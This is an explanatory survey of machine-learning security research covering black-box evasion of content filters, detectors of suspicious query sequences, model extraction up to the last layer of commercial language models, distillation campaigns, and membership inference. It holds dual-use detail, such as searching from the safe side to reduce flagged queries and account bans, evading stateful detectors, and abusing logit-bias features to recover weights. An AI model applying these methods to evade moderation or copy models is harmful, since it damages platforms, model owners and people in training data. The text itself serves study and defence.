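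These results assume that the attacker can submit any combination of feature values and that the classifier doesn't change during the attack. Nelson and colleagues also don't consider secrecy, though they note that queries spread around the ideal input make it easier to guess what the attacker wants.

### Price, rate limits and time

Attacks that relied only on an image classifier's output labels once took over 100,000 queries per picture, and researchers have since cut this by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Using fewer queries saves money and time. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, calculated the cost of attacks at the rates of Google's image recognition service, which then charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries and allowed 1,800 queries a minute. Their best attack would have cost about $20 and taken less than ten minutes for one small picture.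 A less efficient attack used 325,000 queries, which would have cost almost $500 and taken three hours.

A targeted attacker with one important picture can easily afford $20. An indiscriminate attacker who wants to get 10,000 pictures past the filter, each with its own search, would pay $200,000 and need about seven weeks with a single account. This attacker has much more to gain from using fewer queries per picture, or from finding one pattern that works on many pictures.

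The remaining reason to keep the number of queries low is to avoid detection, which may matter most when the target is a filter. A social network that finds a forbidden picture may close the account, while a service that sells image labels has little reason to care what a customer's pictures show.

### Queries that get flagged

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore count two kinds of query. A query is flagged if the classifier labels it as harmful. The attacker's total cost is

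$$Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost when the classifier flags it.

Suppose an attacker blends a harmless picture into a forbidden one in 1,024 steps and wants to find where the filter starts to flag the blend. Repeatedly halving the range finds this point in ten queries, but the filter flags about half of them. Starting at the harmless end and moving one step at a time can take up to 1,024 queries, but the filter flags only the last. A compromise is to move in steps of 32 until the filter flags a blend, then go back to the previous blend and continue in single steps. The "eggs" in the title come from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, and a flagged query corresponds to a broken egg.

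The table gives average costs if every position is equally likely and an unflagged query costs 1.

| Search | Queries on average (at most) | Flagged | Cost if a flag costs 1 extra | 100 extra | 1,000 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 10 (10) | 5 | 15 | 510 | 5,010 |
| Steps of 32, then single steps | 33 (64) | 2 | 35 | 233 | 2,033 |
| Single steps | 513 (1,024) | 1 | 514 | 613 | 1,513 |

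Halving gives the lowest total when each flag counts as fewer than about 8 extra queries, and single steps do when it counts as more than about 480. Debenedetti and colleagues used the rules that social networks published in 2023 to estimate that a flagged query should count as roughly 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones, though the platforms reveal little about how their filters work. Facebook, for example, restricted an account for a day after seven violations but let users upload 1,000 photos to one album.

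*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives a rule for when a flagged query costs $c$ times as much as an unflagged one, for any $c$. The attacker should divide the remaining interval in the ratio $1:c$, with the shorter part at the unflagged end. With $c = 9$, the first query lies a tenth of the way from that end. With $c = 1$, the rule is ordinary halving, and as $c$ grows it approaches a search that moves one step at a time. At $c = 1{,}000$, halving cost about 2.5 times as much as this search.

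A complete evasion attack repeats such searches many times. The attacker picks a way of altering the picture, measures how far the alteration must go before the label changes, adjusts it and measures again. In tests of five existing attacks, the classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries. Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt one of them, RayS, to search from the safe side, and tried both versions on a commercial detector of sexual images. The new version needed 311 queries instead of 225, but the detector flagged only 79 of them instead of 172. If a platform acts against an account after seven violations, an attacker using the new version needs 12 accounts instead of 25.

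Other attacks gained much less. HopSkipJump spends over 90% of its queries on single checks close to the boundary, and about half of those get flagged however the attacker searches. A version that replaced these checks with distance measurements cut the flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but sent 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. Salmani and colleagues point out that unflagged queries add up. An attack with 100 flagged queries might use up 10 accounts on X, while its million unflagged queries would use up about 400 if the attacker opens a new account at each daily limit of 2,400 posts. Their method keeps the single checks but moves them towards the safe side, so fewer get flagged.

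*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender. That seems right for an attacker with one account. Even 79 failed attempts to upload nearly the same picture would look odd to anyone who compared them.

### Detecting a sequence of queries

Defenders can automate that comparison to catch an attacker whose queries the filter never flags. Chen and colleagues proposed the first such detector for evasion attacks. It stores each user's recent pictures as short lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar pictures. For every new picture, it computes the average distance to the 50 most similar earlier ones. If that distance is too small, the service closes the account.

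An attack that used about 14,700 queries set off this alarm 288 times, or once every 51 queries. That is almost the highest rate possible when the detector compares each query with 50 earlier pictures. The attacker would need hundreds of accounts for one picture. Chen and colleagues then attacked their own detector by altering each query so that it looked different but usually kept its label. The best version used a neural network to alter the queries. It succeeded 76% of the time but still set off 97 alarms. An attacker with a single account could avoid every alarm by waiting for the service to delete the old pictures, but if the service kept them for 100 hours, the attack would take over a year.

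The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. At that rate, an honest user who sends 1,000 unrelated pictures can expect one false alarm, and closing the user's account over it would be a serious loss of service. The researchers acknowledge that a real service might need a lower rate.

An attacker can also spread the queries over many accounts from the start, so that no single account sends enough similar pictures to be detected. *Blacklight* (2020) introduced a detector that compares each picture with those from all accounts. The detector rounds the pixel values, cuts each picture into small pieces and looks for matches with pieces of earlier pictures.

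*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) showed that any detector based on similarity must trade missed attacks against false alarms. In a simplified version of its model, each picture is a single number, and the detector treats two pictures as the same if they round to the same whole number. An attacker starts at a whole number and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 32% of the queries round to a different number and escape detection. If the detector rounds to steps of 2 instead, fewer than 5% escape, but it can now mistake pictures from honest users at neighbouring whole numbers for the same picture. The attacker can escape more often by adding more noise, but too much makes the classifier's answers less informative.

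Attackers have exploited this by testing how different two queries must be to avoid an alarm, then searching in steps just larger than that. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) traces the weakness to comparing pictures one pair at a time and proposes looking at whole sequences of queries instead. In *Mind the Gap*, Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) look for patterns in how the pictures change from one query to the next.

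A detector that looks for similar queries can mistake pictures from a fixed camera for an attack, because they are all alike, though usually harmless. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, add a second check to tell the two apart. Their detector first collects similar queries, then tests whether the classifier's probabilities for the original label are correlated over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so these probabilities tend to follow a trend, whereas for camera pictures they mostly go up and down at random.

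In tests on ImageNet pictures with five attacks, this detector caught essentially all the attack queries with a false positive rate of 6%. Blacklight caught 91% with a false positive rate of 42%, and only 54% when the researchers adjusted it to avoid false alarms. More than a quarter of the harmless pictures in the test came from cameras, so Blacklight would probably do better on a typical mix.

The new detector took an average of 45 queries to notice an attack on ImageNet, well before most attacks on image classifiers finish. But it runs the second check only after collecting 15 similar queries, so a single ten-query search for a threshold would finish first. It would also probably miss an attacker who sends the same 100 dissimilar faces for every victim, as Kim and colleagues did. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues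 (2026) found weaknesses in several detectors whose designers had reported 100% robustness, and reduced them by randomly cropping the inputs.

All these detectors look for someone working on one picture. An attacker who makes the altered picture on a surrogate network sends no test queries. An attacker who will accept any misclassified picture doesn't need to search. The classifier that Chen and colleagues protected was 92% accurate, so such an attacker could send unrelated pictures and expect the first error after about 13.

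## Copying a model through its prediction service

A company that has trained a classifier often keeps it on its own servers and charges customers for each prediction. A customer who sends the right inputs can sometimes work out the classifier's parameters from its predictions, or train a good imitation on them, and then stop paying. This is called model extraction. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied it in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, using services where people could upload data, train a model and sell access to it. They mention two motives besides saving money. Someone with a copy of a spam or fraud filter can look for ways past it without sending further queries, and someone with a copy of a model trained on private records can search it for traces of those records.

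### Solving for the weights

The easiest model to copy is a logistic regression that returns probabilities. It multiplies each of its $d$ features by a weight, adds a constant $b$ called the bias, and converts the sum into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. The attacker can undo the conversion:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d.$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds. Each answer gives one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ queries are enough if the equations are linearly independent.

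With two features, three queries will do:

| Input | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | $b = -1$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | $b + w_1 = 1$, so $w_1 = 2$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | $b + w_2 = -2$, so $w_2 = -1$ |

The attacker can now calculate the service's answer for any other input. For (3, 2), the log-odds are $-1 + 6 - 2 = 3$, so the service would return 0.953.

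None of these queries depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send them all at once. The number needed doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training. Tramèr and colleagues copied a set of two-label models with an average of 41 queries and a maximum of 113, which would have cost less than ten cents at the lowest price on Google's service.

Models with more than two labels return several probabilities per query, and each gives an equation for the model's unknown parameters. For one model with 530 unknowns, 265 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs, and 530 queries produced one that agreed on all of them. A small neural network with 2,225 unknowns took 11,125 queries to reach 99.96%. Its equations aren't linear, so a program that solves them step by step can get stuck on a wrong solution.

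Decision trees need a different method. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether income is above a certain amount, and returns the answer stored at the leaf, the end of the path. The confidence value at a leaf often has so many digits that no other leaf shares it, so the attacker can use it to identify the leaf. The attacker changes one feature at a time, checks whether the input reaches a different leaf, and finds each cut-off by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. BigML, one of the services, also answered queries with missing features by returning the output for the point in the tree where it had to stop. This let the attacker uncover the tree from the top down, which reduced the queries needed for one large tree from 101,057 to 29,609.

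The researchers tried these attacks on Amazon's and BigML's services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. Every copy in the table agreed with its original on all the inputs tested.

| Service | What the model predicts | Type of model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Which digit someone wrote | Logistic regression | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Whether a person has a high income | Logistic regression | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
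| BigML | Credit risk | Decision tree | 1,150 | 10.5 minutes |
| BigML | How someone likes their steak | Decision tree | 4,013 | 35 minutes |

The two attacks on Amazon cost 7 and 15 cents. The income model took more queries partly because Amazon sorts each numerical feature into ranges, and the attacker had to find where the ranges begin and end. Each range contains an equal share of the training data, so the boundaries also reveal something about that data.

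### When the service returns less

A service can make copying harder by rounding its probabilities, but moderate rounding hardly helps. In the two-feature example, rounding to two decimal places gives the attacker weights of 1.99 and −1.00 instead of 2 and −1. Rounding to one decimal place gives 1.69 and −1.35, a much worse copy, but it also makes the probabilities much less useful to customers. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five places did not affect their attack against models with several labels. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked much better than one that used only the predicted labels.

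If the service returns only labels, the attacker must find inputs near the boundary where the label changes. For two-label linear models, Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving the equations. For linear models with more labels, an attack that trained a copy on the labels took 26,000 queries on average to reach 99.9% agreement, about 100 times as many as with probabilities. But at Amazon's price of ten cents per 1,000 queries, that copy would have cost only $2.60. Removing the probabilities protects a model whose customers each need only a few hundred answers, but it does much less to stop an attacker who expects to make thousands of dollars by getting past a fraud detector.

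### Accurate, faithful and equivalent copies

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of copy an attacker might want. Let $f$ be the original, $\hat f$ the copy and $y$ the correct label of input $x$. For an *accurate* copy, the attacker maximises $P(\hat f(x) = y)$, the probability that the copy is correct. For a *faithful* copy, the attacker maximises $P(\hat f(x) = f(x))$, the probability that the copy gives the same answer as the original, including when the original is wrong. A *functionally equivalent* copy gives the same answer as the original for every possible input, even one that nobody would normally send.

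If a spam filter wrongly blocks a newsletter, an accurate copy of the filter would let the newsletter through, while a faithful copy would block it too. A thief who wants to use or sell the copy has no reason to reproduce the filter's mistakes. But someone preparing an evasion attack mainly wants the copy to reproduce them, because spam gets past the filter only when the filter makes a mistake.

A copy can give the same answers as the original model and still have different parameters. In a common type of neural network, doubling all the weights leading into one neuron and halving those leading out of it leaves every answer unchanged, so an attacker can't tell the two versions apart, however many queries they send.

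An attacker who wants an accurate copy usually trains a new network on the original's answers. An attacker who wants an equivalent copy has to solve for the weights, which Jagielski and colleagues did for networks with one hidden layer. The table compares some of their results.

| Method | Original | Queries | Test inputs on which the copy agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the answers | Network for small photos (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 88.8% |
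| Training on the answers | Network for small photos (CIFAR-10) | 4,000 | 94.0% |
| Solving for the weights | Network for digits, 12,500 parameters | about 150,000 | 100% |
| Solving for the weights | Network for digits, 100,000 parameters | about 1.2 million | 99.98% |

Solving for the weights took about 12 queries per parameter. At that rate, a classifier with 193 million parameters would take over 2 billion queries, if the method worked on such a network at all. The researchers instead attacked a classifier of that size by training a copy on about 130,000 of its answers. The copy labelled 64.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 84.2% for the original.

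An attacker who trains a copy on a model's answers can't count on making it equivalent to the original by sending more queries. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the exact training data and method used for a network that recognises clothes, but the resulting copies agreed with the original on only about 93% of test pictures and 60% of random inputs. Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, and both affect how a network labels borderline inputs. When the researchers kept both the same, agreement on test pictures still reached only 93.7%, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order.

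Some networks are practically impossible to copy exactly by any method. For example, a network with 24 hidden neurons can give the same answer to every input except those with one particular combination of eight pixel values. With 256 possible values per pixel, an attacker might have to try all $256^8$ combinations, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, to find it, like someone guessing a password. A copy that missed that combination would still match the original almost perfectly on ordinary pictures.

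### Choosing the most informative queries

*Active learning* is a way to train a model with fewer labelled examples by choosing which examples to have labelled. The search for a spam filter's threshold by repeated halving is a simple case. It took ten queries, whereas the attacker would need around 2,000 random queries to get an equally narrow interval on average.

With more features, the attacker can train a rough copy on some random queries, find inputs about which this copy is least certain, send those to the service and train again. When Tramèr and colleagues did this against two-label linear models that returned only labels, they reached over 99% agreement with 827 queries, less than half as many as Lowd and Meek's method needed. Lowd and Meek's method gave a better copy when the attacker could make enough queries for it. For neural networks, choosing queries this way did little better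 than random querying, and the attacker needed about 108,000 queries per model to reach 99% agreement. A rough copy of a neural network may be a poor guide to where the original is uncertain, because a neural network's boundary can take many more shapes than a linear model's.

In theory, too, attackers can reduce their queries most when the model is simple. *ALDEN* (2026) credits Chandrasekaran and others with one of the first proofs that querying uncertain inputs can greatly reduce the number of queries needed to copy linear classifiers and decision trees. It also describes ActiveThief, a 2020 attack that picks its queries from public collections of unlabelled data.

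An attacker can also save queries by training the copy on inputs that the service never labels. The table's 250-query result comes from *semi-supervised learning*, in which the copy predicts labels for the remaining photos and is trained on those predictions as well. The copy reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for ordinary training with 4,000 queries. However, the attacker already had 50,000 suitable photos.

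*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that low query counts like this one mostly reflect the data the attacker already has, and greatly exaggerate the power of the attack. This seems right for the small photos of things like cats and lorries. The attacker could label 250 of them by hand in an hour and would probably get an equally good classifier without the service. For the larger ImageNet classifier, training on the same pictures with their ordinary public labels gave 62.5% accuracy, compared with 64.5% using the victim's answers, so those answers added two percentage points. They would be much more useful for a task where labels are expensive, such as diagnosing a rare disease from scans.

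### Recovering a neural network exactly

The method for solving for a neural network's weights relies on ReLUs, a common type of neuron that outputs zero until its weighted input becomes positive and then rises in a straight line. If an attacker changes the input along a straight line, the network's score therefore changes linearly except at bends, where some neuron switches on or off.

Jagielski and colleagues found a way to locate a bend with five queries. Suppose the score is 1 and flat at position 0, and at position 10 it is 13 and rising by 3 per step. If there is only one bend in between, the two straight pieces meet where $1 = 13 - 3(10 - t)$, which gives $t = 6$. The attacker queries position 6 to check, and any score other than 1 means there is more than one bend. Repeatedly halving the interval would instead take another query for each extra binary digit of precision.

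The attacker then measures how much the slope changes at the bend for each input feature. If it changes by 6 for one feature and by −3 for another, the neuron's weights for those features are in the ratio 2 to −1. A few more queries show which side of the bend the neuron is active on. The attacker must be able to choose inputs freely and see scores with many digits, so rounding the scores defeats the attack.

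An attacker who sees only labels, not scores, can only explore the boundary where one label changes to another. In a ReLU network, this boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and a crease appears where a neuron switches between active and inactive. The attacker can recover each neuron's weights by measuring how the boundary is tilted on either side of many creases, but still has to find out on which side the neuron is active.

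*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reviews progress on this problem. A label-only attack from 2024 needed exponentially many steps to find the active side. Carlini and others reduced this to a polynomial number in 2025, but on trained networks they tested this part of the attack only with access to the network's internals. It involved walking along the boundary from 100 to 1,000 creases for each neuron, which takes a great many queries.

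Ito and colleagues usually found the active side without extra queries. When a neuron is active, its own weights affect the tilt of the boundary, so the angle between the two varies more from one crease to the next. About 50 creases per neuron are usually enough to show this, and the attacker has already collected them to recover the weights. Given accurate information about everything else, the method got 506 of 510 neurons right in a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons.

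They then carried out the whole attack, from labels to a working copy, on networks trained to recognise digits or clothes. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 inputs, but those inputs were random noise, so the result doesn't show directly how often a copy would agree on real pictures.

The researchers collected points on 400,000 creases for each of the six-layer networks, which have about 14,000 parameters. Finding one such point takes many queries, so the total must be at least in the millions. The attack with scores took about 150,000 queries to copy a network with 12,500 parameters, although that network had only one hidden layer.

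The label-only attack may not work on deeper networks. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that a single neuron that is almost always active can block it, because the attacker has to see the neuron switch off, which becomes exponentially harder as the number of layers grows. Ito and colleagues found no neurons in their networks that were always active. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up sorting the points by neuron by several orders of magnitude, and applies the attack to LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network. The speedup reduces the attacker's computing time but not the number of queries.

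### One layer of a commercial language model

Commercial language models are much larger than these networks, and they take words as input, so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount and measure the slope. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) still recovered the last layer of two such models exactly, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

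A language model turns a prompt into a list of $h$ numbers, where $h$ is the model's hidden size. The last layer multiplies this list by a fixed table of weights $W$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Every possible list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same $h$ columns of $W$, and $h$ is only a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens.

Suppose there are four tokens and $h = 2$. Two prompts produce the scores (1, 1, 3, 4) and (2, 1, 5, 5), and a third produces scores that begin 3, 1. The third list must be a mixture of the first two, and the only one that begins this way is twice the second list minus the first, or (3, 1, 7, 6), so the attacker can predict the last two scores without seeing them. The attacker learns $h$ by counting how many prompts it takes before the next answer becomes predictable, and can also recover the columns of $W$ from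 the collected answers, up to the unknown mixing.

OpenAI's service gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bonus to the scores of tokens they chose. The attackers gave four tokens at a time a large bonus, which put them among the top five. By comparing these four with the token that would normally have come first, they learned four scores per query.

| Model | Hidden size | Queries and cost to find the size | Queries and cost to recover the layer |
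|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million, $1 | under 20 million, $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million, $2 | under 40 million, $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million, $200 | under 400 million, $2,000 (estimates) |

OpenAI had approved the experiment and confirmed the sizes, and the researchers deleted the weights afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the probabilities alone wouldn't have stopped it, because an attacker who can still add a bonus to a token's score can adjust the bonus until the model outputs a different token. The best such method needs 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query when the probabilities are visible.

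Carlini and colleagues see no practical use for the stolen layer so far and no obvious way to extract the layer before it. The result matters mainly because nobody had previously extracted exact parameters from a language model in commercial use.

### Copying with millions of queries

An AI company can copy a competitor's abilities without access to its model's weights by asking the model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude without permission. Anthropic says they collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

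Later accusations involve more companies and more queries. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of distilling variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report on Anthropic's findings, attributes 151 million exchanges to a single campaign by Alibaba. These figures come from a competitor of the accused companies and from a rival government, but nobody else is well placed to count the queries.

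Such attackers have little reason to minimize the number of queries. Someone solving for the weights of a logistic regression learns nothing more after $d+1$ answers, while a company training a language model can keep improving it with more examples. The company therefore tries to learn as much as it can from the queries it can afford and can make without being caught. At $1 per 1,000 exchanges, a made-up price that is probably too low for long answers, 16 million exchanges would cost $16,000, a trivial sum for a company that trains large models.

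The attackers care more about avoiding detection than about the price. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily send. The US agencies also describe attackers who spread their requests over several cloud providers and resellers, switch routes automatically when a company blocks one, and check the quality of the answers to see whether a defence has altered them.

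Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data these attackers collect by about 90% to 99%. If the cut applied evenly, a campaign that would have collected 16 million exchanges would now collect between 160,000 and 1.6 million. An attacker would need 10 to 100 times as many attempts to collect the same amount, and each attempt gives the company another chance to detect the attack.

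### Privacy violation or theft

Copying a model violates privacy in the broad sense that the field uses, which includes learning confidential information about the model itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also uses the word this way. But a company's weights aren't private in the way that a patient's records are. Jagielski and colleagues use the term "confidentiality" instead, and describe the model as intellectual property that a thief wants to steal. "Confidentiality" seems the better word when the only victim is the model's owner.

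Copying a model can expose the people whose data trained it. Tramèr and colleagues copied a kernel logistic regression, a model that stores some of its training examples and compares each new input with them. They solved for its parameters and recovered recognisable images of the handwritten digits it had stored. If the examples had been medical scans, the attacker would have obtained patients' data.

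They also copied the simplest of the face recognition networks that Fredrikson and colleagues had attacked. This took 41,216 queries, after which they could reconstruct the faces of all 40 people on their own computer. They estimated that attacking the service directly would take about 20,600 queries per face, or over 800,000 in total, and so reported a twentyfold saving from copying the model first. The saving was probably even larger, because their estimate seems to cover only one step of the search, and Fredrikson and colleagues needed about six on this network.

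The case for calling extraction theft of trade secrets is strongest when the attacker recovers the weights, because the owner paid to produce them, keeps them hidden, and loses income if others have them. However, US trade-secret law generally allows reverse engineering, which means working out how an honestly obtained product works. A customer who pays for $d+1$ answers and solves equations to recover the weights seems to be doing that, although the service's terms may forbid it. This defence is weaker if the customer used fraudulent accounts, because obtaining a secret by misrepresentation is improper.

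Distillation fits the idea of a stolen secret less well, because the attacker never learns the weights and the company sells the answers to anyone who accepts its terms. The US agencies write of "proprietary functionalities and capabilities" and of violated terms of use, which sounds closer to a breach of contract. The exception may be the reasoning that some models produce before they answer. Companies often withhold it from customers, and the agencies list extracting it among the attackers' more advanced methods.

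An attacker can also use the same copy to attack integrity. When Jagielski and colleagues used their recovered networks to make adversarial images, every image also fooled the original network.

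## Testing whether one person's record was in the training data

*Membership inference* is an attack that tests whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model trained on data about cancer patients to predict how they will react to a drug. If an attacker has a neighbour's body measurements and can show that the model was trained on them, the attacker learns that the neighbour has cancer. The attacker already has the record and learns only whether it was used in training, whereas someone who reconstructs a face from a model gets a picture they didn't have.

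Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, distinguish membership inference from learning what a model reveals about people in general. If a model shows that certain visible traits go with a genetic disease, anyone can use that link to guess whether a person with those traits has the disease, even if the model wasn't trained on that person's data. No useful model can prevent such guesses. Membership inference concerns only what the model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

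Such a test works because training lowers a model's loss on the training records, so the model tends to be more confident about those records than about new ones. This difference in confidence is usually largest when the model is overfitted, meaning it has learned details of its training records that don't hold for other records.

### Shadow models

Shokri and colleagues taught a second classifier to recognise this difference. The attack has four steps:

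1. The attacker collects records similar to those the target model learned from and trains several *shadow models* on them, if possible with the same commercial service.
2. The attacker sends each shadow model its own training records and an equal number of others, and marks the answers "in" or "out".
3. The attacker trains a classifier to tell the "in" answers from the "out" answers.
4. The attacker sends the record in question to the target model, once, and passes the probabilities it returns to that classifier.

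The table shows results for models that Google's service trained. Precision is the share of records identified as members that really were members. Half the records tested were members, so random guessing would give 50% precision.

| What the model predicts | Labels | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Precision of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a person has a high income | 2 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
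| Type of shopper | 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Type of shopper | 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Type of shopper | 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Kind of places a person visits | 30 | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
| Main procedure in a hospital stay | 100 | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

Overfitting explains only part of the difference in the attack's precision. The 50-label shopping model and the location model have almost the same gap between training and test accuracy, but the attack was much more precise against the shopping model. Shokri and colleagues suggest that a model with more labels has to retain more about its training records to tell the labels apart.

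An attacker with no similar records can make some by hill climbing, changing a random record until the target model classifies it fairly confidently. This took an average of 156 queries per record, or about 4.7 million for the 30,000 records the researchers made. When shadow models were trained on these records, the attack on the 100-label shopping model was still 90% precise but found only 53% of the members instead of 99%.

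### Why average accuracy hides the harm

For years, researchers mostly judged these attacks by average accuracy, the share of correct answers when half the records are members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, compare two imaginary attacks to show what is wrong with this. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses about the rest. The second is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same average accuracy, because

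$$0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.5 = 0.5005.$$

The second attack is practically useless, while the first exposes one person in a thousand with certainty.

Carlini and colleagues found a real case of the same problem in an attack by Yeom and others, which identifies a record as a member if the model's loss on it is low enough. The attack was right about 60% of the time against a network that classifies small photos (CIFAR-10). But among the 1% of photos with the lowest loss, which should have been the most likely to be members, only 48% were. The attack was much better at recognising photos that weren't in the training data, since the 1% with the highest loss were all non-members.

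They therefore proposed fixing the false-alarm rate, the share of non-members wrongly identified as members, at a very low value such as 0.1%, and measuring the share of members the attack finds. This is now the usual measure.

### The likelihood-ratio test

A loss threshold fails because almost any network is confident about an easy photo, such as a clear photo of a ship, whether or not it trained on that photo. Carlini and colleagues' attack, LiRA, instead tests whether the network is more confident about a photo than networks that never trained on it would be.

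The attacker trains 256 shadow models on random halves of a collection, so that each photo is in the training data of 128 models and missing from that of the other 128. For each model, the attacker takes the probability that it gives to the photo's correct label and converts it to log-odds, written $\phi$. The log-odds roughly follow a normal curve, so a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ are enough to describe each group of 128. The attacker then gets $\phi$ for the target model and computes how much better it fits the "in" group than the "out" group:

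$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}.$$

If $\Lambda$ is above a threshold, the attacker concludes that the photo was in the training data. If the two curves are right, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other test based on $\phi$ finds more members at the same false-alarm rate.

The table gives two made-up examples, with a standard deviation of 1 in every group.

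| Photo | Mean log-odds, "out" models | Mean log-odds, "in" models | Target model's log-odds | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ship | 5 | 5.5 | 6 (99.8% confident) | 1.5 |
| Ship seen from an odd angle | −1 | 4 | 3 (95.3% confident) | 1,800 |

Suppose a target model labels two images of ships correctly, with 95% confidence for an unusual ship and higher confidence for an ordinary one. A loss threshold would pick out the ordinary ship as the likelier training record, because higher confidence means lower loss. The likelihood ratio picks out the unusual ship, since a model that hadn't trained on that image would hardly ever label it with 95% confidence.

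On CIFAR-10, how the attacks rank depends heavily on the measure used. The attack by Long and others, listed in the table, makes confident guesses only about unusual photos.

| Attack | Average accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Long and others | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% |

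On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, the likelihood ratio found 27.6% of members and the attack of Shokri and colleagues 1.6%.

### One chosen record or any member

A targeted attacker wants to know whether one particular record, such as a neighbour's, was in the training data, while an indiscriminate attacker tries to identify any records that were. For example, a blackmailer with a list of people who might have attended a certain clinic can test everyone on it and write to those with the highest likelihood ratios.

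The share of members found at a low false-alarm rate is a good measure of the blackmailer's success. If the list has 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, an attack that finds 8.4% of members at a 0.1% false-alarm rate gives 2,100 correct names and 25 wrong ones. The 22,900 members it misses don't matter to the blackmailer.

For a targeted attacker, that average can be badly misleading, because records differ so much. Suppose the attacker sets the threshold so that 0.1% of models that never trained on the chosen photo would cause a false alarm. In the made-up examples, the attack would then detect the odd ship in 97% of the models that trained on it, and the ordinary ship in 0.5%. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) likewise distinguishes thresholds set for a particular record from those set for a particular model.

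Unusual records are generally the easiest to detect. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 photos with random labels to the CIFAR-10 training data, and the outputs of models trained with and without a given photo differed much more for these than for ordinary photos. A patient with a rare combination of symptoms is therefore probably at greater risk from a targeted attack than the attack's average success rate suggests.

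Either attacker also has to consider how common members are. If a share $\pi$ of the people tested are members, the share of positive results that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}},$$

where TPR is the share of members found and FPR the false-alarm rate. With 8.4% and 0.1%, this is 99% when half the people are members and 46% when one in a hundred is.

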